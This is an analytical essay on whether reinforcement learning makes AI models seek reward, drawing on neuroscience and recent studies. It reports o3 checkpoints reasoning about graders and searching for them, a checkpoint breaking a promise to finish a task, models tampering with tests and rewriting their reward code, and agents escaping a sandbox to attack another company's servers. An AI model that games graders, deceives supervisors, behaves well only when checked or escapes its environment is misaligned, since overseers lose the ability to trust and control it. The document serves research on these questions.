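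Even if Byrnes is right, this is only partly reassuring, because an agent that wants the button pressed may still take the button from its owner. For a language model that learns to write programs, the last noticeable event before reward is the tests passing or a grader approving. Neither is the number that changes the model's weights, but a model that wanted either one could behave much like a model that wanted reward.

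### Models that have read about reward

In 2022, Turner also doubted that thoughts about reward would arise early enough in training to become important. A robot that puts rubbish away in a blue room could think that doing so leads to reward, but it could just as well think that doing so leads to blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up wanting blue walls. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models. They have learned about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them may occur from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts whenever a high score follows.

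Training could give the thought that an action will score well more influence than thoughts specific to each task, because it can occur on every task. Suppose a model succeeds at 100 different tasks, once each. On each task, a thought specific to that task favours the right action with a strength of 1, and the thought that the action will score well favours it with a strength of 0.2. All these thoughts start with a weight of 0, and each time a thought occurs in a success, training raises its weight by 0.1 times its strength. Each specific thought ends up with a weight of 0.1, because it occurred only once, while the thought about the score has a weight of 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. If one of the tasks comes up again, the specific thought adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the preference for the right action, and the thought about the score adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. On a new task, only the thought about the score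 adds anything. In a model with no concept of scores, that thought's strength and weight would both be 0, as Turner originally assumed.

But a wish to do what the user asked would also be active on every task, and training would strengthen it as fast as the thought about the score as long as the grader rewarded what users wanted. The two would lead to different actions only when the grader rewarded something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who have tried to measure reward seeking, suggests that these conflicts drive it. Each time a model correctly judges that its grader rewards something its developers didn't intend, training strengthens its tendency to choose reward over what they intended.

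Inoculation prompting is one way to investigate whether reward-seeking grows because getting a high score conflicts with what developers want. During training, developers tell the model that they intend it to pursue whatever the grader rewards, so it no longer has to go against their wishes to score well. If the conflict is the cause, this should slow the growth of reward-seeking. The researchers doubt that it would stop the growth altogether, because no training process can reward a model for not trying to get a high reward.

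Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Language models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and the models may imitate those systems. Models also follow instructions so well that a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimiser unless someone sets out to make one.

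### Gaming a test and wanting the reward

Language models often get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. For example, a model may write a program that passes the tests the model expects but fails on everything else. Many people took such behavior as proof that Turner was wrong. He replies that it is specification gaming, which he distinguishes from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He blames much of the confusion on the common term "reward hacking", which covers both.

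A model can game tests without thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has simply learned to skip difficult tests. Conversely, a model that cares only about its score may behave well if its grader is good.

Reading what a model writes before it answers does little to show whether it wants reward. Turner gives four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

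He therefore proposes a test with three conditions. When a model must choose between getting more reward and completing the task, it must choose the reward more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks. The preference must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach it. And the model must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. In a stricter version, researchers must also show that the model isn't just acting out what it has read about AI, which they could do by finding the same behaviour in a model that has never read about it.

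An experiment from 2024 comes close to the third condition. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with one it could game through flattery. They then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that computed its own reward, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as support for his view. The result is fair evidence that a model can learn to game tasks without becoming eager to control its reward. But a model could want reward and still leave the code alone, because it expected someone to notice or never considered rewriting it. Developers also now use much more reinforcement learning than they did when this model was trained.

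### Thinking about the grader

A later study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which OpenAI published in March, looked at how often the company's reasoning model o3 thinks about its graders. It used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, from a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. In the study, it means a language model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the situation in the prompt.

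Metagaming became more common during this period, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers want. In the behavior tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on tasks of that kind. The model also wrote more about reward and more often searched the files it could reach for a grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

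The model seemed to do this mainly when it had something to gain. In another test, the prompt said the model was in an evaluation and that a high score would prevent its release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot over training, but not when the prompt said a low score would prevent its release.

However, more thinking about graders didn't always lead to worse behaviour. In one test, the model gave a safety board false answers about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that it had taken on a malicious character, and they say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. But they worry that a model may behave well only where it expects someone to check.

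Later training, between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses in one test and only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another, but raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% in a third. Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In samples of ordinary use of newer models, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

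One critic objects to the concept of metagaming. A language model receives only text, and the text doesn't mark where the situation ends. Two people could write the same prompt, one hoping the model will ignore how it will be scored and the other hoping it will consider how to score well. To work out which of them wrote it, the model has to reason about the author, as good readers do all the time, and that already counts as metagaming. One of the researchers agreed that the field needs better concepts, and pointed out that they had described metagaming as useful reasoning, not misconduct.

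The objection is a good reason not to treat every mention of a grader as a warning sign, but it doesn't explain why the same model, given the same prompts, wrote about graders more often later in training. Even so, a model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, so the study can't show that this reasoning determines what the model does.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader seems to reward. The prompt asks for an even number, but a stray piece of data appears to offer a reward for an odd one. A late o3 checkpoint followed the data more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did, with every wording of the request the researchers tried. It sometimes gave the odd number even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned, or that a person would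 review its reasoning. In some of those cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. It didn't follow the data when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just following whatever stood out.

This test comes closer to making the model choose between reward and the task. But a prompt this odd can lead the model to guess what the researchers are looking for. Some models choose the user in such tests and explain that graders will reward them for it.

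### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking without stating in the prompt what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, so the researchers change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

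They do this with invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that present a false statement as true. Further training on about 4,600 of these documents makes the model treat the statement as a fact. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, so they give the model no examples of AI behaviour to copy.

Early versions of the experiment ran into a problem. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of programming, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite stories. For one copy, the grader prefers double quotation marks in programs and users prefer single ones. For the other, it is the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

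grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about 0 for one that ignores both. Before averaging over many tests, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of rate ÷ (1 − rate), because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is a change of about 2.4, while going from 50% to 59% is a change of only about 0.36.

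They applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training, using three choices of programming style. Besides the grader and users, the documents described the wishes of OpenAI's leadership and of an invented European law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of the three style choices, the six pairs of authorities and two opposite stories per pair. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they had read about. The growth was clear in some tests, but in two of the four main ones it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

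### A promise that depended on the grader

Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model can finish a programming task only by using a tool it has promised its supervisor not to use. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

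| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed little. The opposite belief had a large effect. The copy that expected the grader to reward honesty nearly always kept its promise, even though it had read that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only this copy might have called it honest. In a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

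Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on exploitable programming tasks, where the models learned to tamper with the tests. In one set of short programming tasks, they measured how much the grader's preferences shifted the models' choice between two ways of building a list. The average shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to tamper. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents contained nothing about tampering with tests, so the gpt-oss version seems to have learned something broader than a particular trick. This suggests that specification gaming and reward-seeking, though different, can increase together.

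### How reliable is the measurement?

The researchers checked their method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. In the short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. In the other three tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to their starting model, gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader. A positive gap on its own is therefore weak evidence about what a model is trying to do. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, because any bias in the documents affects both.

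Chance variation is probably too small to explain the main results. When the researchers retrained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. They also concluded that the growing gap isn't explained by later checkpoints learning more from the documents, or remembering them better because they reason for longer. But the gap's growth was observed in a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

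The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show that it became a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it both finished the task and did what it expected the grader to reward, so it never had to choose between the two. It also didn't try to change the reward signal. Byrnes's account fits the results about as well, since a grader's approval is the kind of noticeable thing that comes right before reward.

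### As an end or as a means

A model might follow its grader because it wants approval, or because it wants something else and expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly. The second kind of model would be more worrying, since it would have no reason to behave well once graders lost their power over it. All the results so far fit both explanations, as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges.

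A further experiment could use the documents to change what the model believes about the grader's power rather than the grader's preferences. One copy of the model would learn that a low score leads to retraining, and another that scores have no consequences. If the model wants approval for its own sake, both copies should try equally hard to please the grader. If it wants approval only to avoid retraining, the second copy should stop trying.

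The researchers behind the list think current models probably want approval for its own sake. A commenter on the toy experiment supported this view, arguing that a model with a secret plan would be foolish to give itself away by ignoring a user's request so openly. One of the o3 researchers was not convinced, because the model had not yet been trained with penalties for such behaviour and could reasonably have expected that nobody would retrain it over an odd number. The researcher doubts that this particular model was capable enough to have a long-term plan, but thinks its reasoning was too tangled for anyone to tell.

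### Graded tasks and ordinary use

The o3 checkpoints were never released, and released models have usually had safety training. The released o3 followed the stray reward less often in the toy experiment, but still did sometimes. The original, publicly downloadable gpt-oss-120b tended to favour the grader even before anyone trained it to tamper with tests. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

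The critic of metagaming used GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every day and hardly ever saw it cheat. A model that always pursued its score would be almost useless for open-ended work such as discussing a program's design, which has no score. The critic thinks the model pursues scores mainly when a task looks like the graded tasks it trained on. Others report that models cut corners fairly often in everyday programming, especially on long, unsupervised tasks. These experiences are compatible, because such tasks look much like training.

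The critic also separates reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. Some models have annoying stylistic habits, which they probably learned because graders liked them. Such a model often keeps the habit after its reader complains, which it wouldn't do if it were trying to please the reader. It resembles an animal that acts on a cached value after the reward has lost its worth. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, more like the rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt. A single model may both act on reflex and pursue reward flexibly.

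Research on models' internals supports the idea that context matters. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 has internal signals related to being graded, and that weakening them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Most of the changes were superficial, such as using fewer of the presentation habits that graders like. The signals were less active in ordinary use.

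*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a stronger effect in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that said a program would grade the answer with its activations on prompts that said a person would. Pushing the activations towards the program-graded state substantially changed how much the model lied, gamed tests and chose violent actions in safety tests. The researchers are fairly confident of the result but unsure how to interpret it. The model may have learned to behave worse when it expects a program to grade it, or the push may have changed something else that usually accompanies automated grading.

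## Which conclusions about AI can be drawn from human reward?

Experiments on a particular model can show whether that model follows its grader. Many people argue more generally that trained machines will turn out the way humans did, because human brains also learn from reward. This analogy works only if the feature that people and machines share produces the result. For example, sharks and dolphins have much the same shape, and the shape reduces drag, so someone who has measured the drag on a shark can make a good guess about the drag on a dolphin. Sharks also have gills, but their shape doesn't cause that, so the similar shape is no reason to expect gills in dolphins, which breathe air.

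Two systems can also be alike at one level and different at another. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, but they use different algorithms, and only the sundial fails at night. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch also share an algorithm, since both count regular oscillations, so both run fast if the oscillations speed up. Their mechanisms differ, so only the watch can stop because of a flat battery.

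Animals and artificial agents both have to choose actions whose rewards may come later. In simple tasks they also seem to share part of an algorithm, learning from the difference between expected and actual reward, though their mechanisms are quite different. Blocking can safely be expected in both because it follows from the algorithm. Any learner that depends on such errors, whether it consists of neurons or software, will ignore a light that comes with a tone that already fully predicts the reward. Four common inferences about AI depend on a closer similarity than this.

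### People rarely stimulate their own reward systems

The first inference concerns whether agents will try to control their own reward:

1. Human brains learn from reward, and so do artificial agents.
2. Most people do not try to stimulate their reward systems directly.
3. So agents trained on reward will not try to take control of their reward.

Rats do stimulate their own reward systems if they are given the means. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this by accident in the early 1950s, when a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the place where it had received a current. In the experiments they published in 1954, rats pressed a lever to deliver the current themselves, some of them hundreds of times an hour. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some spent the hour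 on stimulation and ate too little to survive.

The few human cases are harder to interpret, because the patients were ill and some of the experiments were indefensible. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a man who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff took the device away. Heath was trying to make the man heterosexual. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Berridge has suggested that such stimulation may produce strong wanting without much liking.

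Drugs are far easier to get than electrodes, and most people who try them don't become addicted. Anthony, Warner and Kessler estimated in 1994, from a survey in the United States, that about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine and about 23% of those who had used heroin had been dependent on it at some point. These figures give the inference some support. But people usually take drugs in limited amounts, at some expense, and with friends or relatives who may object, so the figures don't show what the same people would do with a free and unlimited supply.

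Human restraint therefore has several causes, and an artificial agent may share only some of them. Most people have never had an electrode in their brain, and getting one would take surgery. People also plan around what a reward would do to them. Steven Byrnes points out that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though they would find the drug rewarding. Some alcoholics act on their learned values rather than the reward of drinking, and take disulfiram, which changes that reward by making drinking unpleasant.

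The best case for drawing conclusions about AI from human reward is that an agent, like a person, could acquire values that make it oppose controlling its own reward. It would have to acquire them before it first tried to take control. This might still worry a developer, because an agent that protects its current values from its reward signal might also protect them from correction.

Agents in training get many more chances to discover a shortcut than a person does. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of successfully changing the grader's files on each attempt at a task. Over a million attempts, we should expect about 10 such changes, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If the change earns a high score, training makes it more likely in every copy of the model that uses the updated weights, whereas heroin changes only the brain of the person who takes it.

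The rat results don't establish the opposite conclusion, that trained agents will seize their reward whenever they can. In the rats, the current reinforced pressing within moments of each press. A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, so altering a stored score wouldn't strengthen the behaviour, and the model would need to have the tendency already. During training, however, one press of a reward button makes another more likely, as it did for the rats and as Turner acknowledged in the case of his cleaning robot. Graders should therefore stay out of a model's reach.

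### A few drives steer a large brain

The second inference is more hopeful, and several researchers have tried to turn it into a design:

1. A few innate drives, such as hunger, steer a large and flexible brain.
2. Engineers can give artificial agents drives too.
3. So a few built-in drives could steer a powerful AI.

*What AI can learn from hunger* (Zador, 2026) begins with a case in which AI agents acted against information they had. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in an environment that should have been sealed. They broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack that lasted several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote beforehand, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but went back to work when another agent urged it on. A few agents withdrew. Almost none tried to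 alert a human.

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Hunger is an example of caring in this sense, because a shortage of energy changes what an animal pursues without the animal having to reason about it.

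Researchers can test the two parts of this definition separately, the first with a probe and the second by changing the network's activations. But caring in Zador's sense isn't necessarily good. A burglar who chooses another house after learning that a break-in would harm someone cares in this sense, even if his only reason is that an injured victim would bring more police. An agent that wanted to cause harm would also care, since expecting an action to be harmful would make it more likely to act. A useful drive has to change behaviour in the right direction, and for reasons that still apply in new situations.

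In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge explains why hunger looks like a good model for controlling AI agents. Small circuits in the hypothalamus work roughly like a thermostat, yet they control a much larger and more capable cortex. Millidge sees this as proof that a simple outer system can keep changing an intelligent learner's goals while the learner still behaves competently. Engineers could then write control systems much more elaborate than these circuits, for example to limit how hard an agent pursues any goal or to make it stop when it is unsure what its goal should be.

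A drive that switches off when a need is met may also be safer than a goal with no limit. Suppose one agent earns a point for every unit of food it stores, and another earns points only for the first 10 units. Once the second agent has stored 10 units, an eleventh earns it nothing. But if there is a 1% chance that something will spoil the food, the agent still has a reason to guard it or to collect more as insurance. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips and is never quite certain that it has counted them correctly.

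Millidge acknowledges that standard model-free algorithms lack this flexibility. He proposes a separate value for each kind of reward, and also draws on work by Emo Todorov, who found a class of problems in which an agent can combine the best policies for several reward functions into the best policy for a mixture of them. One commenter objected that policies often shouldn't be blended. A driver at a junction may have a reason to turn left and a reason to turn right, but averaging the turns would take the car straight ahead. Another commenter replied that the brain seems to deal with this by letting one plan proceed and suppressing the others.

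Small-scale examples show that engineers can give an agent changing needs. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Equipping artificial intelligence motivation* describes an agent that has to eat, drink, play and sleep. If it learned a separate set of actions for each need, it would have to learn about the world four times. Shuvaev and colleagues wrote an algorithm in which motivation can change, and they found that it worked similarly to neurons in the ventral pallidum. These examples don't show that changing needs would keep a more capable agent from doing harm.

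For agents built on language models, *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes two parts, an id that determines what the system keeps pursuing and an ego that reasons about how to do it. The id is meant to keep the system within a range of conditions that lets it persist. Permission to act comes from outside, so the id can change what the system attempts but not what it is allowed to carry out. Nobody has tested the combined system. The separate permission check is sensible because the safety of the design wouldn't depend on the drive alone, but a drive to persist could also give the system a motive to get round the check.

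### Which drives would an AI need?

Byrnes has thought in the most detail about which drives to build into an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that researchers have built an AI that learns like a human brain and ask him what reward function to write. He expects most of the obvious choices to produce an agent that is indifferent to people and willing to lie.

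A grader can punish only the misbehaviour it detects. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from a lie but loses 10 if the grader detects it. In situations where the grader detects half of all lies, a lie earns 2 − 5 = −3 points on average, so the agent learns not to lie. It still learns to lie in situations where the grader detects only 1% of lies, because a lie there earns 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 points on average. People, by contrast, can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has noticed. Byrnes attributes this to innate circuits that respond to a person's thoughts about other people, even when nobody else is present.

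Byrnes describes two rewards of this kind. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes the thought of a friend's approval pleasant and the thought of their disapproval unpleasant, and Byrnes traces pride, honesty and respect for social norms to it. He would not give AI two related human rewards, one for seeing enemies suffer and one for provoking them. He also doesn't want to give AI teenage angst or a desire for status.

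An AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently on heroin, because it would want only to make people feel good. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counter this, since an AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes would let them live as they chose. He finds the combined effect of the two rewards hard to predict and has three main worries about it.

An AI given human-like rewards might apply them to the wrong things. Human brains seem to recognise other people partly through innate responses to faces, voices, movement and touch, and experience then extends this recognition to some animals but not others. An AI with different senses might become indifferent to people, or so concerned about teddy bears that it spends resources on them.

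Honesty might also depend on a chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An AI that was sure nobody could ever find out might not imagine this. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, so the shame may not require a real chance of being caught. Byrnes argues both sides and doesn't settle the question. His third worry is that an agent's desires for particular outcomes will gradually crowd out its desire to behave well while pursuing them. He describes even the plans he is looking for as "doomed", though less so than the alternatives.

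In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes lists intuitions that clash with arguments about the dangers of AI, including the idea that kindness and deference are natural. If he is right that these intuitions come from social rewards, people find kindness natural because they have those rewards, and a mind without them might not be kind. This is speculative, since neuroscientists haven't confirmed the circuits he proposes. But even without his theory, it would be a mistake to assume that kindness comes with intelligence.

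### What hunger can and can't control

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a "steering subsystem" that determines what the rest of the brain learns and when. Its signals are much more varied than the reward functions of today's AI, and more specific to the species. A designer who copied only a few drives, such as hunger and sympathy, would therefore leave out most of the system that makes people behave as they do.

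Hunger also motivates people only to eat, which they may do by farming, shopping or robbing a neighbour. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that hunger is compatible with being a good person, but that almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do so. It argues that developers should therefore meet an AI's wants when they are easy to satisfy, so that it has no need to misbehave to satisfy them. This could help if an AI has such wants, but it would not improve the wants themselves.

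Hunger works because the body can measure its need for energy fairly directly. The brain can track roughly how much energy the body has from hormones, nutrients in the blood and signals from the stomach. No comparable sensor exists for honesty, or for harm to the owner of a distant server. An AI would have to learn to recognise these things, and it could make mistakes or find ways to satisfy the detector without behaving well. People do something similar even with hunger. Millidge mentions people with bulimia, who eat to quiet their hunger and then vomit. He suspects that many people would remove their own limits on pleasure if they could, and describes the brain's defence against this as only partly successful.

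Drives would be most valuable in situations the designers hadn't foreseen, so it matters how well trained dispositions carry over to new situations. The evidence from language models is mixed. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

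These results suggest that a disposition can spread well beyond its training examples, and that training on examples that resemble the test may be a poor way to achieve this. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. Developers can clearly change some broad tendencies, but they can't yet do so reliably.

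Neither source tested an innate drive. Training gives a language model its dispositions by changing the same weights that store everything else it has learned, while the circuits behind hunger are largely separate from the cortex they influence. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, holds that the brain's main learning algorithm differs from that of language models. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he adds that today's language models don't choose their actions primarily through reinforcement learning and search, the methods that worry him most. His reward functions are meant for a different kind of AI, so success with them would provide little evidence about current models, and the results from Claude provide little evidence about his reward functions.

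The inference does support a research programme. Brains show that relatively simple circuits can influence a very capable learner, and engineers have reproduced parts of this in small agents. To build a safe AI this way, they would need a drive that responds to the right things and still works when the agent is powerful enough to interfere with it. Human drives often respond to the wrong things, and they often fail when people are able to interfere with them.

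### Does learning from reward create desires?

Some philosophers connect reward to desire so closely that a trained system might have desires by definition:

1. To desire something is to represent it as a reward.
2. Systems trained by reinforcement learning represent things as rewards.
3. So these systems have desires.

Timothy Schroeder developed the theory behind this argument in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, and he and Nomy Arpaly defended it in *In Praise of Desire* ten years later. Desires usually motivate people, give them pleasure when satisfied, and affect what they learn. Schroeder argues that the effect on learning is the essential one. On this theory, a father desires that his daughter be healthy if his representation of her as healthy tends to produce the signal that drives learning from reward. He doesn't have to think of her health as a reward, or even know that he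 has a reward system.

The theory deals well with desires that people cannot act on. A football fan watching a match at home can do nothing to help the team, so the desire for a win is hard to define as a tendency to act. But each goal may produce a learning signal in the fan's brain. The theory also explains why motivation and pleasure usually accompany desire, since the same brain system influences both.

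The theory requires the system's own representations to produce the reward signal, and a typical language model probably does not meet this condition. When a checker scores a mathematical answer, the checker produces the reward. The model may represent the answer as correct, but that representation doesn't contribute to the score, so a wrong answer still gets 0. We could count the checker as part of the system, much as a brain's reward circuits are part of the person. But then the desire would belong to the whole training set-up, which no longer exists once the model is in use.

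Some artificial agents come closer to having desires. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained a simulated child that learned to predict its caregiver's approval and then used its predictions as rewards. Its representation of an approved action therefore produced a signal that changed its behaviour, which looks like a simple desire on Schroeder and Arpaly's theory. Some people will therefore accept that a program on a 5-by-5 grid can want something, while others will reject the theory or add the requirement that the system have a richer mental life.

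The theory has trouble with cases where learning stops. Suppose a mother took a drug that blocked all learning from reward for an hour. She would surely still want her child to be safe. Schroeder and Arpaly can reply that she still has the capacity for such learning and the drug only blocks it temporarily. A language model with frozen weights seems to lack even that capacity, unless someone connects it to a training program again. But if the model keeps pursuing a goal skilfully for days, it would be odd to insist that it has no desires because its weights aren't changing.

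Butlin takes a different approach in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to give the right output for each separate input. An image classifier has no use for the effects of its answers on the next picture, but a reinforcement learner can exploit such effects, for example by walking away from food to fetch the key needed to reach it. Butlin argues that this ability makes reinforcement learners agents, while systems trained only by supervised learning are not.

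*Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of the world to search through possible futures can also act for reasons. On this account, agency depends on what a system has learned to do, so an agent remains one after its training ends. The account is also more modest than the reward theory of desire, because a system can pursue a goal without having anything like a human wish.

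Language models are hard to classify under Butlin's distinction. They first learn to predict text, which is supervised learning, and many then learn from reward to carry out long tasks. A model that searches files, runs a program and corrects its errors uses the effects of its earlier outputs, so it seems to qualify as an agent, at least while it does such work. It is hard to say how much of that ability comes from reward and how much from imitating people.

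Neither account implies that a trained agent desires reward itself. On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, the learning signal makes the father's wish for his daughter's health a desire, but he desires her health, not the signal. On Butlin's account, an agent's goals depend on the effects it has learned to bring about, such as reaching a piece of cheese. Concluding from either theory that AI wants a high score confuses what creates a desire with its object. A model could still come to desire a high score, but showing this would require separate evidence.

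### Is reward pleasant for the agent?

The fourth inference matters for ethics, since a system that can feel pleasure or pain has interests of its own:

1. In people, reward is pleasant and punishment is unpleasant.
2. Artificial agents learn from reward and punishment in a similar way.
3. So such agents may have welfare.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, concluded that the agents of the time had a very small but nonzero moral importance. Part of his reasoning is that sentience may come in degrees, so a simple learner could have a little of it. He argued that even someone who thinks a system is either conscious or not should allow some chance that these agents are conscious. Tomasik did not consider them an urgent problem, but he expected their importance to grow as industry used more of them.

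There is some evidence that human feelings follow quantities like those in the algorithms. In 2014, Rutledge and colleagues asked people at intervals during a gambling task how happy they were. Their answers depended on recent expectations and prediction errors, not on their total winnings. A win felt better if it was unexpected. The same pattern appeared in more than 18,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Because everyone in the study was already conscious, the results show what makes a person's mood rise or fall but can't show that a prediction error would produce a feeling in a system that otherwise has none.

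The main reply to the inference is that learning is different from liking. Berridge and Robinson's work shows that animals that can't make dopamine still enjoy sweet tastes, although dopamine carries much of the brain's teaching signal. Very simple systems can also learn from punishment. In experiments begun by Adrian Horridge in the 1960s, headless cockroaches learned to keep a leg raised to avoid an electric shock, and later work found that a single isolated cluster of nerve cells was enough. Few people would conclude that the leg was suffering. Tomasik could answer that the leg may matter very slightly, but then his argument gives us no more reason to worry about a trained network than about the leg.

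We also can't tell from the sign of an agent's reward whether its life is going well. Suppose one agent gets 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, and another gets 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad one. If each algorithm subtracts the agent's average reward, both agents receive the same updates and behave the same way. If positive reward were pleasure and negative reward were pain, the first agent would never suffer and the second would never enjoy anything, even though they differ only in a constant that the designer added to the reward.

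We could instead say that the prediction error is what feels good or bad. This avoids the problem of the constant and fits the study of happiness better. But once an agent has learned to predict its rewards perfectly, its errors are zero, so a life of reliable success would feel like nothing. People do get used to good fortune, but most would not accept that a long and happy marriage is worth nothing because it holds no surprises.

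It is also unclear whether a language model's reward reaches the model at all. In GRPO, the training program receives the score after the answer is finished and uses it to update the model, so a slightly different model writes the next answer. A person, by contrast, can enjoy a sweet taste while tasting it. If a language model has experiences while it writes, they would have to come from its processing of the text. The size of the reward can't affect them directly, because the model never receives the reward as input.

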